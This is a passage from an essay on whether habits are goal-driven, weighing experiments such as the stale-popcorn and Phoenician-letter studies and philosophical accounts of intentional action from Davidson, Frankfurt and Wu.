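In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that habits, like other goal-directed behaviour, respond to how much the goal is worth and how likely the behaviour is to achieve it. They accept that habits adjust more slowly when either changes, which they attribute to people paying less attention to the consequences of routine behaviour. They think a habit that continues long after it has stopped serving its original goal has probably become attached to a different one.

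Wood and colleagues replied in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that a familiar context can bring a response to mind without activating a goal. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, had described habit as handing over control of behaviour to cues, such as a place, a person who is usually there, or the action that usually comes before. Goals lead people to form habits, and can start a habit or override it. A habit can serve a goal without depending on it. Someone who reaches for the seat belt out of habit is safer for it, but on this view no thought of safety, conscious or unconscious, has to prompt the movement each time.

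Wood and colleagues also argue that nobody can rule out every hidden goal, an objection that applied to Lewin's theory too. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that Wood and colleagues had dismissed goal-based explanations too easily. Much of the argument is about what a few experiments show.

### Stale popcorn

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The pull of the past*, gave boxes of popcorn to 98 people who had come to see a film at a campus cinema. Some of the popcorn was an hour old, and some was a week old and stale. The participants believed the study was about personality and taste in films. They ate while watching 15 minutes of trailers, and the experimenters weighed the boxes before and after. Participants then rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which served as the measure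 of habit. Another 60 people ate popcorn in a darkened meeting room while watching music videos.

In a second experiment, 89 people ate popcorn in the cinema from a box with a handle that forced them to use either their usual hand or the other one. The table gives estimates, for both experiments, of how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points. A minus sign means that they ate more.

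| Setting | Weak habit | Average habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting room | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 | 1 | −9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | 6 | 13 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, but in the first experiment they still ate about 63 per cent of the box in the cinema. Neal and colleagues report that staleness made no difference to how much these people ate there. In the meeting room it made a large difference. Neal and colleagues conclude that the cinema triggered the eating, and that using the other hand interrupted it and let people act on their dislike.

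The statistical evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The drop of 10 points was not statistically significant, though its standard error is compatible with anything from a drop of about 23 points to a rise of about 4. There is better evidence that the effect of staleness depended on the combination of habit and setting. This pattern only just reached significance in the two experiments (p = 0.043 and p = 0.029, where the usual limit is 0.05). It was no longer significant when Neal and colleagues allowed for how much people liked the popcorn and whether liking mattered less to habitual eaters (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13). They suggest that the second experiment may have had too few participants for this analysis.

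De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, proposes a goal that could explain the result. For people who always eat popcorn at the cinema, an evening there may feel incomplete without it, so even stale popcorn is worth eating. Wood and colleagues reply that such people should then have reported liking the popcorn more. This reply is weak, because someone can value eating popcorn at a film and still think it tastes bad. The second experiment also gives De Houwer's explanation some support. When participants chose between descriptions of what they had been doing, those with stronger habits were more likely to choose abstract ones, such as "part of the movie experience", over concrete ones, such as chewing.

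The results for the unusual hand are harder for De Houwer to explain. If habitual eaters eat popcorn to complete an evening at the cinema, they should have tolerated stale popcorn whichever hand they used. With the unusual hand, they ate about 13 points less stale popcorn than fresh. But this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and De Houwer could say that clumsy eating spoils the experience or makes people consider whether they want another mouthful.

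Kruglanski and Szumowska's explanation, that people pay little attention to the consequences of routine behaviour, doesn't fit this experiment very well. The habitual eaters noticed that the popcorn was stale. They also remembered slightly less about the trailers than other participants, so there is no sign that the screen distracted them from the taste.

De Houwer suggests that people who eat stale popcorn at a film may be pursuing a goal. He writes that if further studies fail to support this explanation, researchers should accept that the behaviour is habitual and not retreat to an "irrefutable claim". Wood and colleagues quote these words as if he were admitting a flaw in his argument, but he was stating when researchers should give it up. A researcher could test the explanation by asking people beforehand how much popcorn adds to a film, then checking whether their answers or their past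 habits better predict who eats it stale.

### Runners and their reasons

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *How do habits guide behavior?*, examined what brings a habit to mind. They showed runners words too briefly to notice and measured how quickly they recognised "running" and "jogging". Frequent runners were faster after words for the places where they usually ran, such as a gym or a forest. Words for the goals they said motivated them to run made no difference. These goals brought running to mind only in occasional runners, presumably because they still had to motivate themselves.

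De Houwer accepts word tasks of this kind as evidence only to the extent that they measure a link between a stimulus and a response. Recognising the word "running" quickly is also very different from going for a run. The result shows what a forest brings to a runner's mind, which could include the pleasure of running there as well as the activity. The failure of the goal words also does not rule out every goal. Someone who took up running to lose weight may still give that as the reason years after they started running for the company or the quiet.

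Other researchers have concluded that habits do depend on goals. Eder and Dignath cite a series of studies in which Aarts and Dijksterhuis found that a habit became automatic only when a relevant goal was active. Habit strength may explain part of this conflict, since Neal and colleagues found that goals did influence habits of moderate strength.

Asking people why they do things is unlikely to settle whether habits depend on goals. Mazar and Wood had coffee drinkers report their tiredness, their surroundings and their coffee drinking eight times a day for a week. Habit and tiredness were about equally related to how much coffee people drank, but the drinkers believed tiredness was much more important. Wood and colleagues take this as a sign that people overestimate how much goals guide their behaviour.

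In a diary study that Neuroscience News reported in 2025, 105 people in the UK and Australia described what they were doing six times a day for a week. By their own account, habit prompted 65 per cent of these behaviours and helped them carry out 88 per cent, while 76 per cent matched their intentions. So at least 41 per cent were both prompted by habit and matched their intentions. Both sides expect this overlap, since Wood and colleagues can say that useful habits happen to agree with people's goals, while Kruglanski and Szumowska can say that goals produce the habits.

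### Failed attempts to create habits

If practice stops behaviour from depending on its outcome, experimenters should be able to produce this change in people, as Adams did in rats. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that extensively trained participants kept responding for a food after they had eaten it to the point of discomfort. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed in five experiments to show that longer training makes people keep responding after an outcome has lost its value.

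Two recent preprints add to these failures. In *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans*, participants trained for three days on two responses, practising one four times as often as the other. The experimenters then reversed the rule, so that responding prevented the reward. In three experiments, they found no evidence that the extra practice made people more likely to keep responding.

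*Habits Need Time* re-examines earlier reports that some people behave habitually after very little training. It suggests that the experimenters may have failed to make the outcome unattractive to these people, so it replaces food with money, which should be easier to devalue. Most participants adjusted their behaviour, and the amount of training again made no difference. A reanalysis of earlier data found that the participants who seemed most habitual were those for whom the devaluation had worked least well, so they may still have wanted the reward.

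*Kicking the habit* (De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) describes a related mistake, in which the experimenter devalues something the participant was not working for. In the game used, people press a left or right key in response to pictures of fruit and receive other pictures of fruit, some of them worth points. In earlier versions, experimenters changed which fruits were valuable, and people sometimes went on pressing as before. De Houwer and colleagues instead told participants directly that the responses that had earned points would stop earning them and the other responses would start. Even extensively trained participants then switched, which suggests that their goal had been points rather than fruit.

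Wood and colleagues think people in laboratories do form habits but can suppress them, because they have time to think and few distractions. They therefore looked at the reaction times from the three studies in *Kicking the habit*. Participants were slower on the items meant to encourage habits than on the others. According to the fitted model, the gap was about 200 milliseconds just after the change and had almost closed after 36 trials. Wood and colleagues infer that participants first had to hold back the old response.

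But they also acknowledge that participants had practised all the items extensively. Differences in practice therefore cannot explain why one type was slower. The slow items were confusing in another way, because a fruit that signalled one key also appeared as the reward for pressing the other. In their 2023 reply, De Houwer and colleagues call the reanalysis misleading and say that a more detailed one supports a goal-based explanation.

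A study by Luque and colleagues (2020) provides better evidence for suppressed habits. Their participants also switched to the correct response when outcomes changed value, but more slowly in the conditions most likely to have created habits, such as after longer training. This matters because habit theorists could otherwise explain any result, by attributing persistence to a habit and change to a suppressed one. The prediction that delay increases with practice can be tested and could turn out to be false.

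### Too little time to choose

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) limited the time people had to suppress a habit. As Wood and colleagues describe the experiment, participants practised extensively at pressing particular keys in response to Phoenician letters. The experimenters then changed the correct keys, and participants learned the new ones easily. However, they still pressed the old keys when they had to respond very fast, and pressed the new ones when they had more time.

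Of the four results, this one most strongly supports the view that a stimulus can prepare a response on its own. The participants knew the new rule and were trying to follow it, and pressing the old key earned them nothing. A hidden long-term motive is also not very plausible, since few people care which key they press for a Phoenician letter.

The slips can still be explained in terms of goals. *Toward an increased understanding of suboptimal behavior from a goal-directed perspective*, a Belgian research project, takes this approach to slips that people make when they lack time, attention or motivation. For example, participants may have wanted to press something before time ran out, and the old key was the first to come to mind. Experimenters could test this by letting participants skip a trial without penalty and fining them for errors. If participants still pressed the old key, a wish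 to respond in time would not explain it. Even if that wish did explain why they pressed a key at all, the old key would still have come to mind first because of practice.

De Houwer also warns against inferring that a response has no goal from the fact that it is fast. People can pursue goals automatically.

Fatigue has effects similar to those of time pressure, and their explanation is equally open to dispute. In a study by Itzchakov and colleagues (2018), people who had just done a tiring task found a message about the dangers of sugar more persuasive than rested people did. But at a drinks tasting afterwards, tired people with a strong habit of drinking sugary drinks kept drinking them, while rested people with the same habit avoided them. Wood and colleagues point out that fatigue changed attitudes and behaviour in opposite directions. But the result also fits Hommel and Wiers's explanation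 of tiredness, since choosing the usual drink takes the least thought.

### The Stroop and Simon tasks

Two laboratory tasks produce automatic responses without special training. In the Stroop task, people see colour words and name the colour of the ink. They are slower when the word and the ink conflict, as when "red" appears in blue, because they can hardly help reading the word. In the Simon task, people might press a left key for a green light and a right key for a red one. The side on which the light appears doesn't affect which key is correct, but people respond faster when the light is on the same side as the correct key.

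Psychologists usually explain both effects as responses that a stimulus triggers regardless of the person's goal. According to Neuroskeptic, Kruglanski and Szumowska suggest that the Stroop effect could instead come from a "well-entrenched goal to read the word". Neuroskeptic asks whether this predicts anything the usual explanation doesn't. If not, the goal is only another name for the tendency to read. It would make a different prediction if the supposed goal could change. For example, if people read because they want to know what the words say, interference should weaken once they are sure the words contain nothing of interest.

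Hommel and Wiers have a better argument, which doesn't require a hidden goal. They hold that these effects occur only because the person intends to do the task. Someone who passes a sign with the word "red" on it doesn't usually say it aloud, and a light on the left doesn't make people's left hands twitch. In the Simon task, the position of the light can affect the hands because the participant has prepared to press a left and a right key.

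The Simon effect disappears if the experimenter gives the response rule after the stimulus, which is evidence that the effect depends on a goal. For example, a participant might see a green light on the left before learning whether green means left or right. If the light's position could activate the left hand by itself, it should do so whether or not the participant knew the rule. But a late rule also delays the response, and the light's position may have lost its influence by then because time has passed. An experimenter could test this by giving the rule first and making participants wait equally long before responding.

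Even if Hommel and Wiers are right that the effect requires an intention to do the task, it does not follow that the response serves a goal. When a green light appears on the left and green calls for the right key, the participant begins to prepare a left press. On this view, they would not have done so without agreeing to do the task, yet the left press makes them worse at it. Similarly, an alarm clock that someone set for work may wake them on the first day of a holiday, when it serves no purpose.

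Researchers can show that a response serves a goal only by changing the value of what the response achieves. Sheeran and colleagues (2005) came closer to doing this in a study that Neal and colleagues describe. The participants had planned to study as soon as they met a particular cue. Such plans can take effect automatically, but participants carried them out only if they also had the goal of studying. The response therefore depended on a goal that it helped to achieve, whereas in the Simon task the tendency to press on the side of the light depends on a goal that it obstructs.

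Hommel could reply that the instructions have made "left" and "right" important to the participant, so a left press does match an active selection criterion. That may describe the mechanism correctly, but the criterion is active because of where the light appeared, and the participant does not want to press left on that trial.

The distinction also narrows the dispute about habits. Everyone in the experiments described above was already doing something on purpose, whether watching trailers or trying to press the right key. The results are therefore compatible with Lewin's view that contexts trigger habits only within some larger activity. They support Wood and colleagues' claim that a response can come to mind even when it serves none of the person's goals, but they don't show that this could happen if the person had no relevant goal at all.

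### What the definition of habit decides

Some of this disagreement comes from the definition of "habit". De Houwer points out that scientific definitions of habit often include a cause. Such definitions describe a habit as behaviour that a stimulus triggers without a goal, usually through an association between the stimulus and the response. Habits then have no goals by definition, and the only open question is whether people have any habits. Kruglanski and Szumowska, quoted in *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, likewise say that such definitions are "begging the question".

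Defining habits by their cause also makes them hard to identify, because behaviour that persists after its outcome is devalued may still serve another goal. De Houwer therefore suggests that researchers might define habits by features that are easier to observe, such as how quickly a behaviour starts in a certain context or how little control people feel they have over it. Experiments could then test whether goals produce such behaviour. He accepts that researchers may have good reasons to keep goals in the definition, because changing someone's goals can change only the behaviour that depends on them.

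He is firmer about leaving out associations between stimuli and responses, since other processes could have the same effect. Logan proposed in 1988 that people store a separate memory of each occasion, and that a similar situation automatically retrieves what they did before. Such retrieval could also produce a response without a goal, but it would give more weight to recent occasions. Experimenters can test for that only if they vary how recently someone performed an action separately from how often.

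Eder and Dignath propose a functional definition, under which an action is goal-directed if it depends more on whether a desired outcome is available than on the context, and habitual if the reverse is true. If Tom drinks his usual beer after work because he wants to get drunk, he should be just as willing to drink something else that is equally strong. If he wants only that beer, and only after work, his drinking is habitual in this sense. Researchers can test which influence is stronger without ruling out every possible goal.

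Testing whether people accept substitutes could also answer the objection that hidden goals are untestable. Wood and colleagues note that, in Kruglanski's own theory, people can pursue a goal by various means, whereas a habit is tied to one response. Someone who eats popcorn to have something to nibble should be about as happy with crisps. The test works less well for De Houwer's proposal. If the goal is a proper evening at the cinema and popcorn is part of that, no other snack will do, so the goal and the habit lead to the same behaviour.

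Whether a behaviour counts as a habit can depend on the definition used, as a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder shows. Patients and healthy volunteers practised sequences of finger movements on a smartphone for a month, until the movements were fluent and automatic. Afterwards, when another sequence earned more money, participants tended to choose it. A reviewer argued that their behaviour was therefore goal-directed and not a habit. The researchers replied that the sequences had all the other features of habits, and called the disagreement a "semantic matter" that left their findings unchanged.

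One of those findings raises a question that neither definition can settle. When patients could choose between the long sequence they had practised and a shorter new one, they tended to prefer the long one, although it took more effort. The researchers took this as a sign of habit, but accepted that the patients might have come to value the familiar sequence for itself, in which case choosing it could be goal-directed. To find out which is true, researchers would have to change how much the familiarity is worth to the patients, as with the driver's familiar road.

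## Whether satisfying some criteria is enough

The patients who preferred a long, familiar sequence of finger movements may have valued its familiarity or chosen it out of habit. Under Hommel and Wiers's 2017 definition, the choice was goal-directed either way, as long as it achieved something the patients wanted, such as earning a little money or making no mistakes.

Hommel and Wiers require only that behaviour satisfy "some criteria held by the agent", so one satisfied criterion is enough. It need not be an important one, and the agent need not have acted in order to satisfy it. If $C$ is the set of criteria an agent holds, and $S(a,c)$ means that action $a$ satisfies criterion $c$, the permissive definition differs from a strict one in a single symbol:

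$$\text{permissive: } \exists\, c \in C : S(a,c) \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \forall\, c \in C : S(a,c)$$

The permissive definition asks for at least one satisfied criterion, while the strict one does not allow any to go unsatisfied.

### The case against demanding every criterion

The best defence of the permissive definition is that almost no behaviour would count as goal-directed under the strict one. Hommel and Wiers point out that almost every action conflicts with some other goal. For example, someone who wants to avoid pain and look after their teeth will fail at one of these whether they go to the dentist or stay at home.

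Suppose a person has ten criteria, and a well-chosen action has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The action then meets all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. A researcher who used the strict definition would conclude that this person usually acts without a goal, when they have only had to compromise.

People compromise, which is a good reason not to require goal-directed behaviour to satisfy every one of the agent's criteria. But this does not yet justify requiring it to satisfy only some, because other definitions lie in between. For example, one could require an action to meet the criterion that prompted it. The trip to the dentist would then count as goal-directed, but the drive to the office would not, because the driver set out for the shops. Plenty of other behaviour would still count.

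### Addiction and irrational choices

Researchers often regard drug use as habitual if it continues despite harmful consequences. Hommel and Wiers reply that the harm shows only that the drug use conflicts with what society approves of or with another of the person's own goals, such as living a healthy life. The drug use could still serve a different goal.

They also doubt that researchers can call such a choice irrational. Nobody knows whether a particular smoker will die early from smoking, and even if we knew the risk, no objective procedure determines how much risk is reasonable. There is also no common scale for comparing a fairly certain pleasure with an uncertain illness. By the usual standards of impulsiveness, much of what pioneers, artists and inventors do would count as impulsive too.

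The argument shows that the harm a behaviour causes doesn't prove it has no goal. Someone can know that a drug is ruining their health and still take it for the high. But the argument doesn't show that they do take it for the high. They may enjoy the high even if it isn't what keeps them using the drug. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether the person would keep taking the drug if it no longer produced a high.

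Another of their examples shows how easily a satisfied criterion can be used in place of this evidence. When asked in a neutral setting, most male students say they are reluctant to have unsafe sex. They become less reluctant after drinking alcohol and watching a film in which an attractive woman seduces them. Hommel and Wiers see no reason to call this change irrational, because many students meet their partners when far from sober, and finding a partner is one of the main developmental goals at that age.

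But the goal of finding a partner fits only the sex. It doesn't require going without a condom, which is what made the behaviour look irrational. These particular students also may not have had that goal in mind, even if it is a typical developmental goal for their age group. The permissive definition doesn't account for either problem, since it requires only that the behaviour as a whole satisfy some criterion.

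### Could any behaviour fail?

A claim can apply to everything and still be informative. Every known cell stores its genes in DNA, which is worth knowing because biologists could recognise a cell that didn't. Hommel and Wiers claim that their definition arguably covers all human behaviour studied so far. This would be informative in the same way if they could describe a behaviour that would count against it.

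That is difficult, because people hold many criteria and some are as vague as "do something good". Suppose the person with ten criteria makes a random movement that has an independent 20 per cent chance of meeting each one. The chance that it meets at least one is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. With thirty criteria, it is 99.9 per cent. If every action also usefully tests predictions about the world, then no action can fail to serve at least that purpose.

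Hommel comes close to accepting this consequence in his 2021 article. He revives the physiologist William Carpenter's 1852 suggestion that many spasms and tics come from the same ideomotor mechanism as ordinary actions, but from ideas that are inappropriate or too dependent on context. In that case, Hommel writes, all behaviour might be intentional, though some intentions may be less functional than others.

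A critic can also object that we can always find a satisfied criterion after the fact. If the driver ends up at the office, we can say they wanted a familiar road, and if they end up lost, we can say they wanted a change. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) raise a similar problem, which they call the black-box problem. Psychologists often explain wide ranges of behaviour by a motive or need without explaining what it is or how it produces the behaviour. Murayama and Jach regard motivation as a pattern that people read into regularities in behaviour and experience, and want researchers to describe the mental processes that produce those regularities.

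Hommel's theory partly meets this demand, because it describes how a criterion could affect the choice of an action. But we can't tell from a general mechanism which criteria affected a particular choice. If our only evidence that a driver likes familiar roads is that they took one, saying that they like familiar roads only redescribes what they did.

### Five cases

Five behaviours make it easier to see what the definition lets through.

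- A doctor taps a patient below the kneecap and the lower leg kicks. The patient had been hoping for a healthy reflex, so the kick gives them what they wanted.
- A man with a tic jerks his shoulder. Like many people with tics, he feels an uncomfortable urge beforehand, and the movement relieves it.
- One of Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles approaches a lamp. It has two light sensors, each of which drives the wheel on the opposite side. Light from the left speeds up the right wheel, and this turns the vehicle to the left, towards the lamp.
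- A driver who set out for the shops takes the easy road to the office.
- A woman who needs to print a document kicks the printer when it jams.

Each behaviour satisfies some criterion that an observer could name. The definition gives a reason to exclude only the vehicle, because the phrase "held by the agent" suggests that the vehicle itself must have the criterion. Three further conditions narrow the range of behaviours that count.

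### The agent held the criterion beforehand

One could require that the agent held the criterion before the behaviour began, in some internal state that a researcher could in principle identify separately from the behaviour. This would exclude criteria that an observer makes up afterwards. It would also exclude the vehicle, because its wires only relate the brightness at each sensor to the speed of a wheel, and nothing inside it stands for being near a lamp.

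Not everyone would accept this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes Daniel Dennett's view that one may attribute mental states to anything if doing so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, the vehicle could hold the criterion "be near the light". Barandiaran and colleagues even allow that bacteria have the goal of continuing to exist, although bacteria don't represent it. A bacterium would then be goal-directed without any internal criterion.

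Dennett's view still avoids naming criteria after the fact, as long as the observer makes the prediction in advance. But a successful prediction doesn't show that a criterion took part in choosing the behaviour. Hommel and Wiers need the criterion to have taken part, because their theory explains actions by criteria inside the agent.

The angry kick barely meets the criterion. The woman's urge to hit the printer may arise a fraction of a second before her foot moves, but it only has to be present before she selects the movement. She need not have planned the kick or thought it a good idea.

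### The agent selected the action because it met the criterion

The knee reflex meets this condition, since the patient hoped beforehand for a healthy reflex. But the hope played no part in causing the kick. The tap stretched a thigh muscle, and a signal travelled to the spinal cord and back to the same muscle. The reflex no longer counts as goal-directed if the agent must have selected the action because it would meet the criterion.

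Philosophers have long discussed other ways in which someone can get what they want without acting to get it. On the standard view in the philosophy of action, an action is intentional if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way, but philosophers have found it hard to specify what the right way is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early versions of the view referred only to beliefs and desires, while most philosophers now think that intentions play a separate role.

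In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man drives to his uncle's house to kill him for the inheritance. On the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The death satisfies one of the nephew's criteria, and his plan caused it by putting him on that road. But he did not hit the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle.

Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused a movement that satisfied it, but he did not let go intentionally.

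The standard view has no agreed way to exclude such cases. Hommel's mechanism suggests one that can be used here, because it specifies how a criterion leads to an action. The criterion has to excite an event file that contains the matching effect, and that file has to win the competition. The climber's desire unnerved him instead. This solution gives "because" a definite meaning, but it depends on the mechanism, for which the evidence is incomplete.

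The angry kick has the same structure as the climber's case if one looks at the wrong criterion, printing the document. The woman's wish to print it helped cause the kick, since the jam frustrated that wish and her frustration led to the kick. But she did not choose the kick as a way to print the document, though she may have chosen it in order to hit the printer.

### Directed at a criterion without satisfying it

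Replacing "satisfy" with "selected because" also includes actions that the 2017 definition seems to leave out. Someone who reaches for a cup and closes their hand on air has acted in order to grasp it. If "grasp the cup" was their only criterion, the action satisfied nothing and would not be goal-directed under the 2017 definition. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu describes someone who pours tea into a mug that cracks from the heat. They fail to make tea, but they controlled the pouring and were making tea until the mug broke.

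An action can be a response to two criteria and satisfy neither, even when nothing goes wrong. In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston describes experiments by Wolpert and colleagues in which people had to start reaching before they knew which of several targets was the right one. Their hands started towards a point between the targets. That direction hits none of the targets but keeps each within reach, and one cannot explain it without mentioning them.

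Satisfying a criterion is neither sufficient nor necessary for an action to be goal-directed. That depends on whether the action's expected effect matched the criterion and helped to get the action selected. Hommel's theory already refers to expected effects, so Hommel and Wiers could easily accept this correction.

### The action would change if the criterion did

"Selected because" can refer to the past or the present. Natural selection may have preserved the knee reflex because it helps people stay upright, and the driver first chose the road to the office because it led to work. In each case an effect explains why the behaviour exists, though that effect may no longer influence the behaviour. The third condition is that the behaviour would change without new training if the agent's present criterion changed. This excludes an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer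 wants, at least with respect to the food's value.

Harry Frankfurt's account of action explains why such sensitivity matters even when nothing goes wrong. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argues that a movement is an action if it occurs under the person's guidance, whatever set it off. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready to intervene if necessary. When a person's pupils adjust to changes in light, a mechanism in the body, rather than the person, guides the movement.

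On the drive to the office, the driver was guiding the car along the road, since they would have corrected it if it had drifted out of its lane. But they didn't notice that the destination was wrong, so they were not ready to correct it and were not guiding the drive in that respect.

The criterion must have selected the action, and it isn't enough that the action was sensitive to it. The climber would have kept his grip if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight, so his movement depended on his desire even though he didn't let go on purpose. Likewise, the woman would not have kicked the printer if she had not needed to print anything.

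An action can also lack this sensitivity even when the agent chose it for the criterion in question. For example, a smoker who wants both nicotine and company may light a cigarette for both reasons, but would have lit it for either alone. The condition is therefore more useful as evidence than as part of the definition.

The table applies the conditions to the five behaviours, with the kick judged against two criteria.

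| Behaviour | Criterion | Satisfied? | Held beforehand? | Selected because of it? | Would change with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee reflex | Show a healthy reflex | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vehicle | Be near the light | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tic | Relieve the urge | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Probably |
| Drive to the office | Take an easy road | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Untested |
| Angry kick | Hit the printer | Yes | Just | Yes | Yes |
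| Angry kick | Print the document | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Rewiring the vehicle would change its behaviour by changing how it responds to light, but the vehicle has no separate criterion that the rewiring could alter or leave in place. With a thermostat, by contrast, one can turn the dial from 18 to 21 degrees without changing the heating system.

### Goals and results that only reinforce

The tic is hard to classify because the man expects relief and gets it, but that expectation may not be why he moves. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, separates three ways behaviour can have a purpose. In one, effects that he calls functions help to keep a behaviour going without being represented in the agent's mind. The other two involve an expected result, which has a different role in each.

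When a behaviour has a true goal, the process starts from the goal. The agent compares it with the world, finds a mismatch, and looks for an action that would remove it. In what Castelfranchi calls an anticipatory classifier, the process starts from the situation:

$$\text{condition} \rightarrow \text{action} + \text{expected result}$$

A condition triggers the action, along with an expectation of its result. If that result occurs, the link between condition and action grows stronger. When a driver brakes automatically, they expect the car to slow down, but on this account they did not start from a wish to slow down and then choose the brake as a means.

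Castelfranchi applies the distinction to guilt. People who treat others fairly also avoid feeling guilty, which may reinforce their fairness. But he thinks they usually aim to be fair, and that it would be a mistake to say they act to avoid guilt. A result can therefore be expected, welcome and reinforcing without being the goal.

On one reading of the tic, the man wants relief and jerks his shoulder to get it. On the other, the urge triggers the movement, and relief only strengthens the link between them. Removing the urge would stop the tic in both cases, but preventing the movement might show which reading is right. If relief is the goal, the man should look for another way to get it, as a driver whose brake pedal fails reaches for the handbrake. A classifier does not search for alternatives and would at most trigger the same movement again.

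Castelfranchi asks how much human behaviour people take to be goal-driven when it is only conditioned. He thinks people may act against their own preference because a conditioned expectation overrides an intention, and then explain the action with reasons that are not the real ones. This seriously challenges the permissive definition, since relief, ease and familiarity could all reinforce a behaviour without guiding it. But Castelfranchi offers no experiments to support his model, and he describes the article as work in progress. He also says that the two kinds of control turn into each other. Stopping at a red light becomes automatic with practice, but requires a real decision when an ambulance approaches from behind.

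Hommel's 2021 definition of a goal excludes purely stimulus-driven systems by requiring that an agent can behave differently in the same situation. The 2017 definition has no such requirement. Castelfranchi's classifier closely resembles a purely stimulus-driven system. Under the 2021 definition, a satisfied criterion and a correct expectation would not be enough.

### Controlled in one respect and automatic in another

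According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and Davidson held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. When someone turns on a light and so alerts a burglar, there is, on a common view, only one event. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar". Like Hommel and Wiers, Anscombe and Davidson require only one to be satisfied, but they also specify which description the event was intentional under.

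Wu develops this idea in response to a puzzle about automatic behaviour. To act is to exert control, but much of what people do is automatic, and an automatic process seems by definition not to be under control. This suggests that people hardly ever act. Galen Strawson had argued something similar about thinking. Someone who sets out to imagine a pink elephant can only specify what they want and wait for the image to arrive, which Strawson compares to waiting for a dart to land after throwing it. Wu points out that the argument would apply to the body too. Someone who reaches for a glass doesn't decide on the exact path of their arm, the force of their grip or the order in which their muscles contract.

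Wu's solution is to ask about control separately for each type of thing the agent does. At any moment, an agent could respond to many things in many ways and has to connect one of them with one response, which Wu calls the Many-Many Problem. An agent controls an action with respect to a type, such as "kicking a football", if performing it solves the problem in line with an intention to do that type of thing. With respect to any other type, the action is automatic. A footballer controls the kick as a kick, while its exact force and path are automatic. The agent is passive only if an event is automatic in every respect, as when a doctor tests a patient's knee reflex.

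An experienced pianist likewise controls which piece they play, but no longer has to intend each note or finger movement. Wu argues that the pianist has not lost control by practising, because practice lets them play the piece in many different ways, which a beginner cannot do.

The same approach works for criteria. An action is goal-directed with respect to a criterion if the agent held that criterion beforehand and selected the action partly because it was expected to meet the criterion. It is goal-directed without qualification if this is true of at least one criterion. Hommel and Wiers's definition can keep "some" if it replaces "satisfy" with a condition about selection. This allows the kick to be goal-directed with respect to "hit the printer" but not with respect to "print the document".

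Wu supports the form of this definition more than the conclusions Hommel and Wiers would draw from it. His notion of control depends on what the agent intends, but criteria include preferences the agent never turns into an intention. The driver did not intend to take a familiar road, so on Wu's account the turn was automatic in that respect, even if a liking for familiar roads helped to select it. Hommel and Wiers would still call the turn goal-directed.

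Many philosophers would allow an intention to be unconscious when the agent acts. Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, discusses Davidson's example of a cook who absent-mindedly adds spice to a stew. The act seems intentional because the cook could explain its purpose if asked. Schlosser thinks it also matters how the habit began. If the cook used to add spice with a conscious intention, or acquired the habit in some other way and later endorsed it, the automatic act is intentional in a derivative sense, provided the intention is still accessible.

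Taking the road to the office has the right sort of history, because the driver deliberately chose it many times. But if a passenger had asked where they were going, the driver would have answered "to the shops". The intention the driver could have reported did not match the turn, so on Schlosser's account the turn was probably not even derivatively intentional.

Schlosser also describes a case in which an action has a goal but no such history. Someone may absorb a stereotype from their culture, and meeting a member of the stereotyped group may then activate a goal to be rude without their noticing. They then adapt their rudeness to the situation, which a fixed response could not do. Schlosser is inclined to say that this behaviour is goal-directed but not intentional. Some of the experiments behind the example are in doubt, because attempts to repeat them have failed or found much smaller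 effects. Still, the case shows that Hommel and Wiers need not claim that everything goal-directed is intentional, even though Hommel later suggested that it might be.

### How much a criterion has to contribute

Requiring that a criterion partly explains the selection is weaker than requiring that it determines the action. Burnston argues that intentions seldom determine what people do in any detail. An intention to pet the dog leaves open which dog, which hand and how firmly, and the right way to pet a dog depends on the animal. According to Burnston, the decision results from competition between event files, and an intention put into words can only bias that competition. On the usual view, by contrast, the motor system carries out what the intention specifies.

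Burnston also doubts that any one kind of mental state does everything philosophers expect of an intention. The cause of an action is sometimes an event file, sometimes an image of the result, and sometimes a sentence the person says to themselves. This gives researchers a reason to use the more neutral word "criterion", but they still need to identify what the criterion was in a particular case.

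If criteria only bias a competition, their influence comes in degrees. A preference for easy roads might raise the chance of turning towards the office from 50 to 51 per cent, or from 10 to 90. The turn would be goal-directed with respect to "easy" in both cases, so calling it goal-directed doesn't show how much the preference influenced it. Setting a minimum level of influence would be useful in practice, but any particular figure would be arbitrary.

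### What the goal is when an action meets only part of it

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, suggested in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) how an agent's criteria relate to its goal. An acceptable course of action usually has to satisfy a set of constraints. People may call one of them the goal, but Simon thought this choice was largely arbitrary, and that the whole set would more accurately be called the goal.

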